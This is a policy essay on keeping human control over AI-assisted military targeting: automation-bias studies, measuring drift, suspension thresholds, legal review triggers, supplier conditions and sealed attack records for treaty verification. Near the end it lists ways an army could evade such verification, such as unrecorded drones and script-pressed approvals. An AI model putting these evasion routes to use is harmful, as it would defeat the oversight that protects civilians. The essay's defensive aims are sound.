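People in a simulator know they are being tested and probably try harder, so the score reflects their ability more than their usual behaviour. A bad score is strong evidence that judgement has weakened, but a good one is only weak evidence that it hasn't. Reviewers should compare the score with how operators handled real proposals that were later confirmed to be right or wrong. If operators catch 80% of wrong proposals in the simulator and 50% in the field, more training won't help much, because they already know how to spot them.

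In a simulator, testers can also easily ask the operator to identify a vehicle before the software's label appears. An operator who gets the vehicle wrong from the start needs a better picture or more training. If he is right at first but changes his answer to match a wrong label, the cause is automation bias.

Testers should compare the operator's unaided answers with answers he gave before he started using the software, because he may have learned its mistakes. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who classified images with a biased AI learned its errors, and they made no fewer of them after the researchers took it away.

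### Experiments on automation bias

Several experiments have used this before-and-after method. In the largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, each judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still under test.

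People changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Participants who got every practice aircraft right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

The curve measures how much people relied on advice, not how often it misled them. The advice was often right, and changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible, so the curve doesn't show that a little knowledge of AI is dangerous. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to learn about AI, so the result can't show that a short course would make an operator more gullible.

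Cadets at the US Military Academy took the same test in May 2025. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 of them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could work out the right answer from the picture. When the AI's advice was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to it an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer it recommended in 3.9% of rounds and the civilians in 9.0%.

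The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, and whether it was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is generally sensible, but in the experiment the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right, so the cadets were trusting a label. The invented unit's operators could make the same mistake for months if they trust the software because of its approval tests and nobody tells them that its error rate has doubled.

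Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and infer that people are more prone to distrust algorithms than to overtrust them. This part is less convincing. They count 516 trials for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%), so the 45% probably includes many trials in which people already had the right answer and had nothing to change. They concede that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

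*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. Participants saw eight aerial pictures in succession for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they then decided whether to fire a missile.

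In a laboratory study, 135 people reversed their identification 58% of the time when a robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In an online study, 423 people did so 67% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

The task explains much of the difference from the cadets. Holbrook's participants couldn't check anything, because the symbol had disappeared, and their only further information was the robot's opinion. Those who changed their answer had also been less confident beforehand, averaging about 49 out of 100 in the laboratory, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. The researchers say that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for detecting threats. The result is still a warning about drone operators who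 have to judge a blurred vehicle at dusk with nothing to compare it with.

### When soldiers ignore the machine

An Australian experiment found no sign of deference to recognition software. In August and September 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed officer trainees short films of a stranger approaching a soldier and asked them to decide whether to shoot (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Some films carried a correct label of the kind that such software produces, some a wrong one and some none. The labels made no significant difference to the decisions of the first 54 trainees. The researchers suspected that the films were too clear for anyone to need a label, so they blurred them for another 27 trainees, but the labels still had no significant effect.

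The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real effect. The second group made 324 decisions, or roughly 108 for each kind of label, so the experiment might not have detected even a difference of 10 percentage points.

The trainees acted independently of the software but were still often wrong. In some of the films, the stranger produced either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. According to the researchers' model of the clear films, trainees facing someone in military clothing made the right decision 94% of the time when the object was a rifle but only 32% of the time when it was a camera, meaning they usually shot the person with the camera. A correct label from the software made no measurable difference, so an operator who ignores software can be as dangerous as one who always obeys it.

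The most realistic study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a close replica of a real military system that recommends targets. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but more detailed information removed the difference. He found no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear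 limitations.

This seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers simply obey software. But soldiers who trust software less than they trust an intelligence officer aren't necessarily checking it. They could approve fewer of its recommendations and still be no better at telling the good ones from the bad. For the invented unit, the decisive figure is how many wrong proposals get through, which a comparison of approval rates doesn't measure.

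The effect of the extra information is also ambiguous. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, but Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely. An army that adds explanations to its screens should check whether operators then reject more of the wrong proposals, because explanations that only raise approvals may lead operators to accept more of the software's mistakes.

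### From volunteers to crews

In 2023, Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect soldiers to do the identification task differently. Their later work with Resnick Samotin undermines this argument, because cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while civilians identified 52%, hardly better than guessing. If even cadets differ that much from civilians, one can infer little about trained crews from the civilians' error rates.

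The cadets aren't crews either. They were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and earned a little course credit for a test of about 12 minutes. The comparison group came from nine countries and had taken the test three years earlier. West Point's training plausibly explains the cadets' better results, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. They want the experiment repeated with sergeants, other branches of the military and officers later in their careers.

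Training and experience may also have opposite effects on judgement. Crews know their targets and equipment better than volunteers do and have more reason to care about the outcome, but they also spend months with software that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. About half the advice in the aircraft test was wrong, compared with one proposal in 25 in the invented unit.

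The choices also differ. In the aircraft test, people had to call every aircraft friendly or hostile, while a drone operator can refuse a proposal because he isn't sure. Whether he does may depend on how his commander reacts, and none of these experiments included a commander. They also measured only what happens when an adviser is wrong about something on the screen, not whether people notice what the software failed to mention, such as the bus behind the truck.

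An army therefore can't copy a rejection rate from these experiments into its approval papers, but it can use their methods to test its own operators at approval and again after three, six and twelve months, with wrong proposals as rare as they are in service. It should track each operator separately. If the weakest operators transfer out and new ones replace them, the unit's average could stay at 80% while everyone who remains gets steadily worse.

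## When has a system drifted too far, and what should follow?

Suppose a test shows that an operator in the invented unit now rejects 70% of wrong proposals, down from 80% at approval. His commander can't tell from that figure alone whether to send him back to work, retrain him or ground his drone. Someone has to decide beforehand how large a drop is too large and what must follow. Existing law and policy contain few such thresholds, and most of them apply only once somebody reports a change.

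### Triggers that already exist

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't define "new". A 2006 ICRC guide includes weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review, so a rewritten recogniser would probably qualify. A lawyer could also argue that the invented unit adopts a new method of warfare when one approval comes to cover every military vehicle on a road. But someone would first have to tell the lawyer about the change, and crews seldom report a habit they haven't noticed.

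As treaty law, the duty binds only parties to the Protocol, which do not include the United States or Türkiye. But membership is not a reliable sign that a state conducts effective reviews. According to a United Nations transcript from the last week of the GGE's talks, Ukraine pointed out that some states outside the Protocol have developed effective reviews while some parties have none.

Two clauses in the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS dealt with change more directly, though only for autonomous weapons. One prohibits the software from "significantly" modifying mission parameters without human intervention. It doesn't restrict the crew, so a commander could still widen the search area by hand every week. It also allows small changes to add up. If the software learned to search one minute longer on each flight, no single change would be significant, but after sixty flights a one-hour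 search would take two hours.

Under the clause on modifications, states should review any change that has "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Britain proposed the word "material" instead, because lawyers who review weapons are more used to it. The chair then used "material" throughout his revised draft of 3 September because, according to a United Nations transcript, he found words such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. Lawyers usually call a fact material if it could affect a decision. By that standard, reviewers would ask whether knowing about the change might have led them to a different decision, which is a better test than how much code an engineer rewrote. But they would still assess each change separately, even though several immaterial changes can together have a material effect.

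Britain also objected that the draft called for checking whether a modification complied with IHL, rather than how it affected the weapon's ability to comply. Shrinking a recogniser to fit a cheaper computer breaks no law in itself, but it could make a drone that was safe over open country unfit for villages.

A United Nations transcript of 3 September records that the United States could not accept the modification clause. Russia wanted to delete a sub-paragraph it considered redundant, apparently this clause. Ukraine had defended the clause as a safeguard against misuse. Brazil considered the whole paragraph "absolutely central" and suggested referring to substantial changes in the circumstances in which states can lawfully use the weapon. The chair set the paragraph aside for later.

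The clauses on mission parameters and legal reviews apparently survived, since Türkiye put its reading of both on record hours before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. Whether the modification clause survived is less clear. The chair didn't mention it when he presented the adopted report the following week, and *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) doesn't list it among the cuts. Since the United States joined the consensus, either delegates rewrote or removed the clause, or the United States dropped its opposition. The clause would not yet be legally binding in any version.

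The Pentagon's 2023 directive goes further. As well as monitoring and renewed senior approval for substantially different autonomous weapons, it requires testers to check that critical safety features haven't deteriorated after a change to the system. The table shows what these triggers would catch in the invented unit, assuming for the sake of argument that they all applied to it.

| Change in the invented unit | Would an existing trigger catch it? |
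|---|---|
| The manufacturer replaces the recogniser | Yes, under all of them |
| Ten small updates each make it slightly worse | Testers check each one, but perhaps none is big enough for a new review |
| The drones start flying over villages | Only the directive's monitoring duty, if the monitors learn of the move |
| Operators stop checking the map | No clear trigger |
| One approval comes to cover a whole road | Yes, because the software now selects the targets, but only once somebody notices |

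None of these rules contains a figure. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, a speaker from Nottingham University objected that the draft's phrase "adequately reliable" did not set a clear standard. The delegates later cut the requirement, so they never clarified the standard.

### A floor, a permitted loss, or both

An absolute floor applies to every unit, whatever its baseline. An army might decide that no unit may exceed 16 wrong engagements per 1,000 proposals. Such a limit is easy to explain, and nobody can move it by approving slightly worse performance each year. But a good unit can deteriorate badly before anyone has to act. A unit that began at 2 wrong engagements per 1,000 proposals could see that rate rise eightfold and still comply, even though a change that large almost certainly means something has broken.

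A permitted loss starts from the unit's own baseline. If the limit is 1.5 times the baseline, the good unit must stop at 3 wrong engagements per 1,000 and the invented unit, which began at 8, must stop at 12. A unit with a baseline of 20 could go up to 30, however, so this rule alone is most generous to the worst units. It also gives manufacturers and armies a reason to report a poor baseline. Using both rules and applying whichever is stricter avoids most of these problems:

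limit = the smaller of 16 and 1.5 × baseline

The permitted loss must be measured against the original baseline. If the rules instead allow each software update to cause up to 10% more wrong engagements than the previous version, the invented unit's rate could reach 0.8% × 1.1^n after n updates.

| Version | Wrong engagements, as a share of proposals | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80% | 1.00 times |
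| Fourth update | 1.17% | 1.46 times |
| Fifth update | 1.29% | 1.61 times |
| Tenth update | 2.07% | 2.59 times |

Every update complies with the rule, but the tenth version produces more than two and a half times as many wrong engagements as the original. A limit of 1.5 times the original baseline, or 1.2%, would have stopped the fifth update.

Comparing each version only with the previous one also makes the deterioration very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.8% from 0.88% at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 200,000 proposals for each version. With far fewer, they could honestly report ten times in a row that they had found no significant change. Comparing the tenth version with the original would take only about 1,400 proposals for each.

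If an update cuts the rate to 0.4%, the army could tighten the limit to 0.6%, but manufacturers might then hesitate to release improvements they couldn't sustain. A fair compromise is to send a warning when performance falls well below the best level achieved, and to keep the original limit for suspension.

### One total or several floors

Besides wrong engagements, an army assessing control has to consider whether operators have enough time, whether the abort command works and whether investigators can reconstruct an attack. It should probably report these separately rather than combine them in a single score.

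Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, do so for cyber weapons that choose their own targets. They rate each weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state using it understands it (U), can predict its targets (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit its decisions afterwards (A). They then multiply each rating by a weight and add up the results:

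score = w_U × U + w_P × P + w_O × O + w_T × T + w_A × A

The weights add up to 1. If all five were equal, a weapon that nobody can stop but is perfect in every other respect would score 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which looks like a good mark. Nayak and colleagues reduce this problem by giving override a weight of 0.30, understanding and prediction 0.25 each, and time and audit 0.10 each. A weapon with no override can then score at most 0.70.

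They derive the pass mark from an imaginary borderline weapon:

pass mark = (1 − w_O) × π + w_O × (1 − 1/R)

Here, π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. With π = 0.85 and R = 15, the pass mark is 0.875. They acknowledge that no court has adopted that ratio and that their weights are illustrative. For wholly civilian targets, the pass mark rises to 0.98, so a perfectly controlled weapon would still pass even though the attack would be unlawful. They reply that a pass never proves compliance.

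A more serious weakness for detecting drift is that high ratings on other components can still offset a poor rating for override. A weapon with 0.60 for override and full marks for everything else scores 0.88 and passes, even though the borderline weapon has 0.93 for override. On Nayak and colleagues' scale, 0.5 means that stopping the weapon depends on a channel that may be unavailable. They concede this weakness and require reviewers to check every component as well as the total. But any weapon that reaches the borderline on every component also passes on the total, which makes checking the total redundant.

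A total can also hide drift. Suppose the enemy jams the abort link and a weapon's override rating falls from 0.95 to 0.70. Meanwhile, the army analyses the weapon's behaviour more thoroughly, which raises the rating for understanding from 0.60 to 0.90. If override has a weight of 0.30 and understanding has a weight of 0.25, each change is worth 0.075, so the total stays the same.

Ratings also depend on who assigns them. The researchers gave a well-governed hypothetical defence system 0.91, but three instances of a language model that hadn't seen their scores gave it 0.80 to 0.82, a failing score. All eleven documented cyber operations fell far below the pass mark in both sets of ratings. Such a score may therefore identify very poor control, but it is too imprecise to measure a modest loss.

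Separate floors for each condition avoid the trade-offs. The limits below are as invented as the unit.

| Condition | Baseline | Warning | Review | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals per 1,000 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong proposals that operators reject | 80% | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Wrong engagements per 1,000 proposals | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Time available per proposal | 120 seconds | 90 seconds | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
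| Abort commands that work in tests | 98% | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| Sampled attacks with complete records | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

The operator who now rejects 70% of wrong proposals has reached the level that triggers a review. A crew with five drones per operator, which leaves 24 seconds per proposal, would have to stop.

The row for wrong engagements is necessary because small declines in the system's accuracy and in operators' ability to catch its errors can add up to a serious problem. If 50 proposals per 1,000 are wrong and operators reject 75% of them, each figure alone triggers only a warning, but together they produce 12.5 wrong engagements, enough for a review. If 60 are wrong and operators reject 70%, the result is 18 wrong engagements, and the unit must stop. A combined measure is useful as an additional limit but can't replace the others.

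Separate floors can also stop a unit that does no more harm than before. In the earlier example where better software hid weaker operators, wrong engagements stayed at the baseline, but the unit would now be suspended because its operators' rejection rate was 60%. Suspending it makes little sense if the operator is there only to reduce the average number of errors, but more sense if the operator is also a fail-safe for when the enemy finds a decoy that fools the software. An army should decide which role the operator has before it sets the floor.

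Graded levels let the response match the seriousness of the loss, but a unit can get used to a warning, much as the shuttle engineers got used to damaged seals. Deadlines help prevent this. A warning unresolved after 30 days could lead to a review, and a review unfinished after another 30 days could lead to a suspension.

### How much proof a unit should need

Before a suspended unit returns to service, its army might want to show that the rate of wrong engagements is below the baseline of 0.8%. Suppose testers run n independent trials, each consisting of one proposal and the operator's answer, without a single wrong engagement. If the true rate were 0.8%, the chance of this would be 0.992^n. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

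n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.992) ≈ 373

At 30 proposals an hour, 373 trials take one drone about twelve and a half hours. If one wrong engagement occurs, the testers need about 590 trials in all to support the same claim. The trials must also resemble the unit's real work. Testing the drone 373 times on the same truck in the same field would prove very little, and a run without errors over open country wouldn't show that the drone is safe over villages.

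A single mistake in 373 trials is enough to fail this test, so a unit that hasn't drifted, with a true rate of 0.8%, would fail 95% of the time. Even a unit with half that rate would fail 78% of the time. A fairer test would check whether the rate is below the limit of 1.2% and would allow a few mistakes. To give an unchanged unit an 80% chance of passing at the same level of confidence, the army would need about 4,000 trials. With a limit of 1.6%, it would need about 1,200, because a limit further from the baseline takes fewer trials to test.

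Many results will fall in between. Suppose 500 trials produce 7 wrong engagements, a rate of 1.4%. An unchanged unit would do at least this badly about 11% of the time, so reviewers can't prove that it has drifted. But the unit can't prove that its true rate is below 1.2% either. The drones therefore keep flying if the reviewers must prove drift, but stay on the ground if the unit must prove that it is still sound.

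The rules therefore have to state who carries the burden of proof. It seems reasonable for the army to carry it before approval and after a suspension, when the army is asking for permission to attack. While an approved unit is in service, reviewers should need some evidence of drift to stop it, but much less than a scientific claim requires.

### Who chooses the acceptable loss

Reviewers can estimate that a unit makes 12 wrong engagements per 1,000 proposals and calculate how certain that estimate is, but they cannot calculate whether 12 is acceptable. That depends on how they weigh the harm to people in the wrongly attacked vehicles against what the unit achieves and what the army would use in its place.

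The same judgement determines how much evidence is enough to stop. Let p be the probability that the unit has drifted, M the net harm of missing drift for another month, and F the net harm of grounding a sound unit for a month. Suspension does less harm on average if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

Suppose missed drift does as much harm as 8 extra wrong engagements. If a false alarm does as much harm as 2 wrong engagements, the unit should stop using the drones once the probability of drift exceeds 20%. If a false alarm does as much harm as 24, because nearby infantry depend on the drones, the unit should keep using them until the probability exceeds 75%. Two armies with identical test results could therefore make opposite decisions without either miscalculating.

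A false alarm endangers the commander's own soldiers, whom she knows, while missed drift endangers villagers she will probably never meet. She has useful knowledge about F, but she shouldn't set the limit alone. Testers can report what the unit can measure, and lawyers can rule out illegal options. A minister who answers to a legislature should set the acceptable loss, and commanders should be free to make it stricter.

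Nayak and colleagues would require legislative authorisation, not just an executive order, for autonomous cyber weapons whose permitted target types include civilian ones. A parliament can't debate every drone's error rate, but it could set the maximum rate a minister may accept. Nayak and colleagues also outline a panel of 8 to 15 experts in law, AI governance and military matters to choose the weights for their score, though they haven't convened it. Such a panel could show how far experts disagree, but its members would have no authority to accept deaths on the public's behalf.

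A limit of 12 wrong engagements per 1,000 proposals does not make any of the 12 acceptable, whoever sets it. An operator who sees a bus beside the truck must still refuse the engagement, even if the unit has had no wrong engagements that month.

### What should happen when a unit crosses a limit

The right response depends on the cause.

| What reviewers find in the invented unit | First response | Condition for lifting it |
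|---|---|---|
| An update made the recogniser worse | Reinstall the previous version | The new version passes the saved tests |
| The drones are flying over untested villages | Restrict them to open country | Tests over villages and renewed approval |
| Operators have too many drones | One drone per operator | A trial shows that they can handle more |
| Operators have time but miss wrong proposals | Take them off live attacks and retrain them | They pass a fresh set of test cases |
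| One approval covers many vehicles | Return to one approval per vehicle | Review and approval as an autonomous weapon |
| Nobody can find the cause | Suspend all attacks | The full approval procedure |

Narrowing the limits on use is often the quickest remedy. When extra flights at dusk had raised the unit's share of wrong proposals to 10%, banning those flights would have cut the share to 3% the same day, without any change to the software. The unit would have lost some targets, but it could have kept working while testers looked for a better solution.

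Retraining is popular because it costs little and lets senior staff avoid blame, but it only helps operators who lack a skill. Others may need a lighter workload or a better display.

During a suspension, the drones could still fly surveillance missions without munitions, while another unit uses a separately approved procedure to decide what to attack. Other units with the same software should learn of the suspension at once, since their systems may have the same fault.

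Reviewers must also re-examine every attack since the last good test, because nobody knows when the drift began. If that test was 90 days ago and the unit receives five proposals a day, it has handled 450 proposals since then and attacked about 414 objects. Some of these attacks may require an investigation under IHL, and families may be waiting to learn why someone died.

Each renewal of approval should require repeating the original tests under current conditions. The officials who decide should see the new figures next to those from the first approval, so that they know how much human control has been lost in total, not just since the last renewal. They may accept a lower baseline if it is still above the minimum standard, but they must sign the decision and give their reasons.

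### Limits written before deployment

A commander in the middle of an offensive is badly placed to decide that her drones have to stop. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. The control directive would record, before deployment, what people authorise an autonomous weapon to do when events move too fast for them to follow or so slowly that nobody can stay attentive. People could then deliberate properly beforehand and remain responsible for the result.

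Devitt is mainly concerned with authorising action in advance, but an army could use the same document to withdraw permission. The invented unit's directive might require operators to stop approving targets if they have less than 30 seconds per proposal for an hour, if the abort command fails twice, or if more than a tenth of the day's proposals are outside the approved terrain. As with other checks, the commander could tighten these conditions herself but not relax them.

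The medical comparison is limited because a commander decides what happens to other people, who haven't agreed to it, rather than to his or her own body. The directive can establish who is responsible for an attack, but it lacks the consent that gives a patient's directive its moral force. It can also become outdated. Someone who wrote it for empty farmland may not have thought of refugees on the road, so it should require operators to stop and ask when they meet conditions it doesn't cover. It should expire after a month, or earlier if the unit moves.

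### When a unit can't afford to stop

Officers will object that a unit under attack can't switch off its defences just because a percentage has changed. They are often right about the ship's gun, even if it misclassified too many objects in last week's drill. Patriot crews faced a version of this problem when they had to ask permission before firing.

Nayak and colleagues have the same difficulty with cyber defence. Some defensive systems score badly because they have no real-time override, a deliberate design choice since their value lies in working faster than people. One option is to treat the missing override as a real defect, since nobody can stop such a system when it misfires. Another is to set a separate threshold for cyber defence that gives more weight to prediction and audit, but the researchers admit that this reopens the argument about how to choose the weights.

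The objection shows that immediate suspension is sometimes the wrong response, but it doesn't show that limits are useless. A navy could allow the gun to keep firing at objects approaching the ship, in directions free of civilian air traffic, until the attack is over. The gun would then stay off until someone had reviewed it. The approval should also require a fallback, because a crew without one will always have a reason to keep using the gun. The fallback could be a second gun, a crew trained in manual fire or an older software version that passed its tests.

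In an emergency, human control may drop below the army's threshold as far as the minimum standard, but the law still applies. If the gun can't tell an airliner from a missile, the captain must not leave it on automatic under a busy air route, even during an attack.

A drone unit that hunts vehicles has a weaker case because it can usually wait, but infantry facing an armoured column may depend on the unit. Its directive could allow attacks on armoured vehicles in that column for six hours, with one drone per operator, and still forbid attacks on lorries.

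Any such exception is open to abuse, since an army at war can claim to be under attack for years. Sri Lanka raised a similar worry on 3 September about the words "as feasible" in the GGE's revised clause on human judgement, according to the United Nations transcript. It feared that states might justify unmonitored attacks in intense fighting by claiming that monitoring wasn't feasible. An emergency exception should therefore lapse after 24 hours unless someone outside the unit renews it, and every use should be logged. If the unit has needed the exception on 20 of the past 30 days, the emergency has become its normal operating conditions, and it needs a new approval for them.

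## Who can check that a military keeps to its own limit?

The rule that someone outside the unit must renew an emergency exception is only as strict as the person who applies it. A colonel at the same headquarters is outside the hypothetical drone unit, but may need its attacks as badly as its commander does. A parliament or a foreign government has less reason to be lenient, but also knows much less about what the drones do.

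### Why outsiders know so little

An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, compares autonomous weapons with nuclear programmes. A state that secretly enriches uranium needs rows of centrifuges, which inspectors can find. Autonomy depends mostly on software, so an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely operated one and may differ from it by a single setting. A technician in the invented unit could switch the approval step off before a flight and back on afterwards, and neither a satellite photograph nor a video of the strike would show the change.

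Examining a weapon's wreckage sometimes helps with checking, as it did after the strike in Zaporizhzhia, where Ukrainian officials say the drone's code was unencrypted. Investigators can learn less from wreckage when an army encrypts its software.

A limit on drift is even harder for outsiders to check than a ban on autonomous attacks. To learn that the invented unit's operators now reject only 60% of wrong proposals, they would need the test results or the log of rejected proposals, along with reviewers' findings about what the objects were. Armies keep such records secret, partly for good reasons.

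### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | What they can see | What they can compel | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The military's own testers and lawyers | Nearly everything, including logs and live crews | Whatever the minister or commanders have authorised them to order | Problems their superiors would rather not hear about |
| Parliaments and auditors | Budgets, reports, witnesses and some secret files | Testimony, spending cuts and new laws | The setting on a particular flight |
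| Suppliers | Their own design and code, but use only if they have access | Better terms before a sale, or an end to updates and service | Use on secret or disconnected systems |
| Other states or an international body | Wrecks, intelligence and whatever the state hands over | Sanctions or diplomatic pressure, and disclosure if a treaty requires it | Attacks that nobody reports, and careless approvals |

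Outside checks can't replace the military's own staff, because only they can plant wrong proposals in a simulator, rerun the saved test pictures and question an operator the same afternoon. But their careers may depend on officers who want the drones to keep flying. They would be more independent if they reported to the minister and could suspend a unit without its commander's consent. The Patriot missile's record in the 1991 Gulf War is a good reason to have outside review as well, because independent analysts and a congressional inquiry disputed the Army's claims of success.

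A parliament can summon officials and cut off money, but it has to know what to ask. The public learned of the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 only through the press, two months later. A law could instead require a yearly report on each weapon, listing the original baseline, the current figures, every suspension and every use of an emergency exception. A small committee with security clearance could read the full version. It would need its own engineers to check how hard the tests were, because even a 98% success rate for an abort command may come from very easy tests.

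### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers know the product better than any parliament does, and they can set conditions before they hand it over. In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, tried to hold the Pentagon to two conditions. It would not provide Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes.

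Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for defence. But he considered current AI models too unreliable to run such weapons and said that the required safeguards didn't exist. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in either use. The department objected to a company dictating how it makes operational decisions, which it said could endanger operations and soldiers.

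By their own accounts, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who could hold it to that. The Pentagon has a point about authority, because voters can't remove a company's chief executive and a commander can't plan around a supplier who might withdraw in the middle of a battle. But "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because American policy permits them if they pass the required reviews. The department said it had no interest in such a use, but a later official could decide otherwise without breaking the contract.

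The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a different law. Both rulings were interim, and later decisions may have superseded them. Neither settled whether the government may treat a supplier this way for insisting on its terms.

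Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's conditions, the company would have had trouble checking that they were followed. A supplier can monitor use on its own servers, but not on a classified network or on a drone that flies without a data link, unless the contract gives it access. Its main sanction, ending the contract, is also weak if a competitor will sell a similar product without conditions. And Anthropic's exclusion of fully autonomous weapons wouldn't have covered a unit like the invented one, whose operators approve every target.

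A military can also use contracts to set terms for its supplier. A concept note for a SIPRI event, posted on UNODA's meeting page, describes procurement as the phase in which armies specify how people and machines will interact, and carry out legal reviews and assurance. The invented unit's army could refuse to buy any drone that lacks a complete log, a record of each software version and a physical key for the mode that needs no approval. Testers and auditors would then have evidence to check, whether or not the supplier ever sees it.

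### Sealed records of each attack

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Sharkey chairs, proposed a check that other states could use. ICRAC's *Working Paper #2* concedes that it is virtually impossible to verify that software has no autonomous option, and that states would find the attempt far too intrusive. It therefore proposes a tamper-proof system that would let a treaty body verify after a particular attack that a person directly controlled it (in the loop) rather than merely supervised it (on the loop). States would keep records of every engagement and hand over specific ones on request.

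A cryptographic hash can make such records tamper-evident. A hash function H turns a file of any size into a short string, commonly of 64 characters. If someone alters a single pixel of a recording, the string changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that gives the same string. In the invented unit, the check could work like this:

1. During each attack, the drone and the console record what was on the operator's screen, when the operator approved, which mode and software version were running, and when the munition left.
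2. The console calculates a seal from the new record and the previous seal: seal_n = H(seal_{n−1}, record_n).
3. At midnight the army sends the latest seal to the treaty body and keeps the records themselves. It sends a seal every night, even without an attack, so that the deposits don't reveal how busy the unit is.
4. If a state has grounds to suspect that a strike was autonomous, the treaty body asks for the record of that strike, along with the seals before and after it.
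5. The body recalculates the seals. If they match the deposit, its experts examine whether a person approved the target.

Because each seal depends on the one before, changing the record of attack 200 would also change the seals of attack 201 and every later one. So the army couldn't secretly alter an earlier record. The treaty body would learn nothing about an attack until it opened the record. States worried about secrecy should find sealed records easier to accept than an inspection of their code.

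The treaty body could also request attack records at random. If 5% of a unit's attacks had no human approval, a random sample of 59 records would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If the share were 1%, the body would need 299 records. This assumes that every attack is recorded and that the records show whether a human approved it.

### What the seals would miss

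A dishonest army could fly some drones without recorders and deny that the strikes were its own. The sealed chain of records would still look perfect because those strikes were never part of it. Investigators would have to use wreckage, witnesses or intelligence to link the strikes to the army, and then ask why no records exist. An honest army's records may have gaps too, for example when jamming cuts off a drone before it sends its data. The treaty would have to set how many missing records count as a violation.

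The army could also falsify a record before sealing it, since a seal proves only that nobody has changed the file since the deposit. If the drone strikes at nine in the morning and the army deposits the seal at midnight, staff have fifteen hours to film an operator pressing "approve". Hourly deposits would leave less time. A simpler fraud would be to have a script press the button, so that the system records an approval no person gave. A camera pointed at the operator would make that harder, though many crews would resent it.

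An operator who carelessly accepts every proposal in two seconds is still in the loop, so the military wouldn't need to falsify the record to pass a test that checks only whether a person gave the command. Experts could look at how long the operator took and what was on the screen, but they would then be judging how much control is enough, which states haven't settled.

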